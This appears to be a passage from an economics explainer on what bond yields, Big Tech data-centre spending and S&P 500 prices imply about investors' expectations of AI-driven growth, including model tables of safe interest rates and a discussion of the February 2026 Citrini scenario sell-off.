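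The rise in yields around open releases may also be due to chance. It was the less certain half of the result, and in some of his tests Björkegren could not distinguish it from the general trend in yields. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

### What spending on data centres implies

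Wachter and Wachter look at corporate spending on AI rather than bond prices. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $755 billion in 2026 and about $1.09 trillion in 2027. Companies that spend this much will go bankrupt unless their profits grow to match, so the spending shows that their managers expect that growth.

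In their model, investors require a return of 15% a year, AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year, and companies add equipment until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover its cost. At that rate of depreciation, investment of $155 billion a year was just enough to maintain equipment worth $620 billion. The $2.45 trillion that the companies are spending between 2024 and 2027 would replace what wears out and expand the stock to about 2.7 times its old size. Companies in the model hold equipment in proportion to its productivity, so this spending implies that their managers believe AI has become about 2.7 times as productive.

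One such jump adds about 5% to the economy by 2030, because AI starts out as only 3% of it. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. The table includes the safe interest rate after 2030 with risk aversion of 3. Without AI, the rate in their model is 3.63%.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | Safe real rate afterwards |
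|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 3.81% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 4.00% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 4.18% |

Even in the bottom row, the safe rate is only about half a point higher than without AI. The table's rates are for an economy in which AI keeps its 2030 share. If AI took over the whole economy, later jumps would raise average consumption growth by almost 4 points a year, yet the safe rate would still be only 4.16%. The extra return on shares over safe assets would rise by about 3 points instead. In the simple equation with γ at 1, each point of steady growth adds a full point to the interest rate. The safe rate rises less here because the growth comes in rare jumps, and people who worry that the next jump may not arrive value safe bonds.

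These results weaken the argument that low interest rates show investors don't expect an AI boom. An investor who believed the results could expect an enormous boom and still accept a real yield not far above normal.

The estimate depends on managers being right, or at least sensible. Telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that five companies that each hope to win the same market may also together build too much, but they point out that some executives predict much faster growth than the model does.

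Spending on data centres is almost no evidence of whether managers expect the economy to end. Equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year has to pay for itself quickly. At a required return of 15%, about 86% of its value comes from what it earns in the first five years, and 98% from the first ten. A company whose managers were sure that the economy would end in 2036 would build nearly as many data centres in 2026 as one whose managers expected it to last forever.

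### Why share prices alone say little

Chow and colleagues prefer to forecast AI from interest rates rather than share prices, because faster growth can raise or lower share prices. Many explanations fit the current price of American shares.

In May 2026 the S&P 500 had a dividend yield of 1.06%, and thirty-year TIPS yielded 2.7%. The total return that investors require from shares is the TIPS yield plus the extra return they require for holding shares. Subtracting the dividend yield from that total gives the dividend growth that would justify the price of the index.

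| Extra return that investors require | Growth in dividends that justifies the price |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6% a year |
| 3% | 4.6% a year |
| 1% | 2.6% a year |

Wachter and Wachter choose the first row, round the growth to 7%, and conclude that after 2030 there is about a 4% chance each year of another jump in AI productivity. An investor who is less afraid of shares could pay the same price while expecting almost no benefit from AI. Dividends also leave out the money companies spend buying back their own shares. Shareholders therefore receive more than 1.06% a year, and the price requires less growth than the table shows.

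Changes in share prices should be more informative than their level, but model releases have produced no clear change. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved around releases as they did around random dates, whether the news about AI was good or bad. This seems odd if news was leaking to bond traders two weeks early, since Nvidia's shareholders had at least as much reason to care about it.

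Share prices are so volatile, however, that a real effect could be hard to see. Suppose Nvidia's shares typically move by 3% a day. Over a window of 61 trading days, chance alone would typically move them by about 23%, and the average over 30 separate windows would be off by about 4%, so an effect of 5% per release could easily be missed. Overlapping windows make the test even weaker. Bond yields are much steadier, which is one reason to look for the effect there.

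Share prices sometimes react visibly to an idea about AI. In February 2026 they fell after Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a scenario set in 2028 in which AI replaces office workers so quickly that spending and share prices collapse. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, published a rebuttal. The Mercatus Center called the essay "famous but flawed" in the summary of its interview with Halperin.

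The essay was a story about the future, and if it contained no new facts, it is unclear why it would move an efficient market. Investors may have learned something from its reasoning, or they may have sold because they expected other readers to sell. If they took the scenario seriously, the fall could have been rational. If shares would lose half their value in such a crisis, an investor whose estimate of its probability rises from zero to 5% should pay 2.5% less for them.

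A 2.5% chance of extinction would lower prices by the same amount, so we can't tell from the size of the fall which danger investors had in mind. Bond prices would help, because fear of a crisis like Citrini's should raise the price of a safe bond, while fear of extinction should lower it. But if γ is above 1, expectations of faster growth could also lower both bond and share prices, so a fall in both could mean that investors had become either more afraid of extinction or more hopeful about growth.
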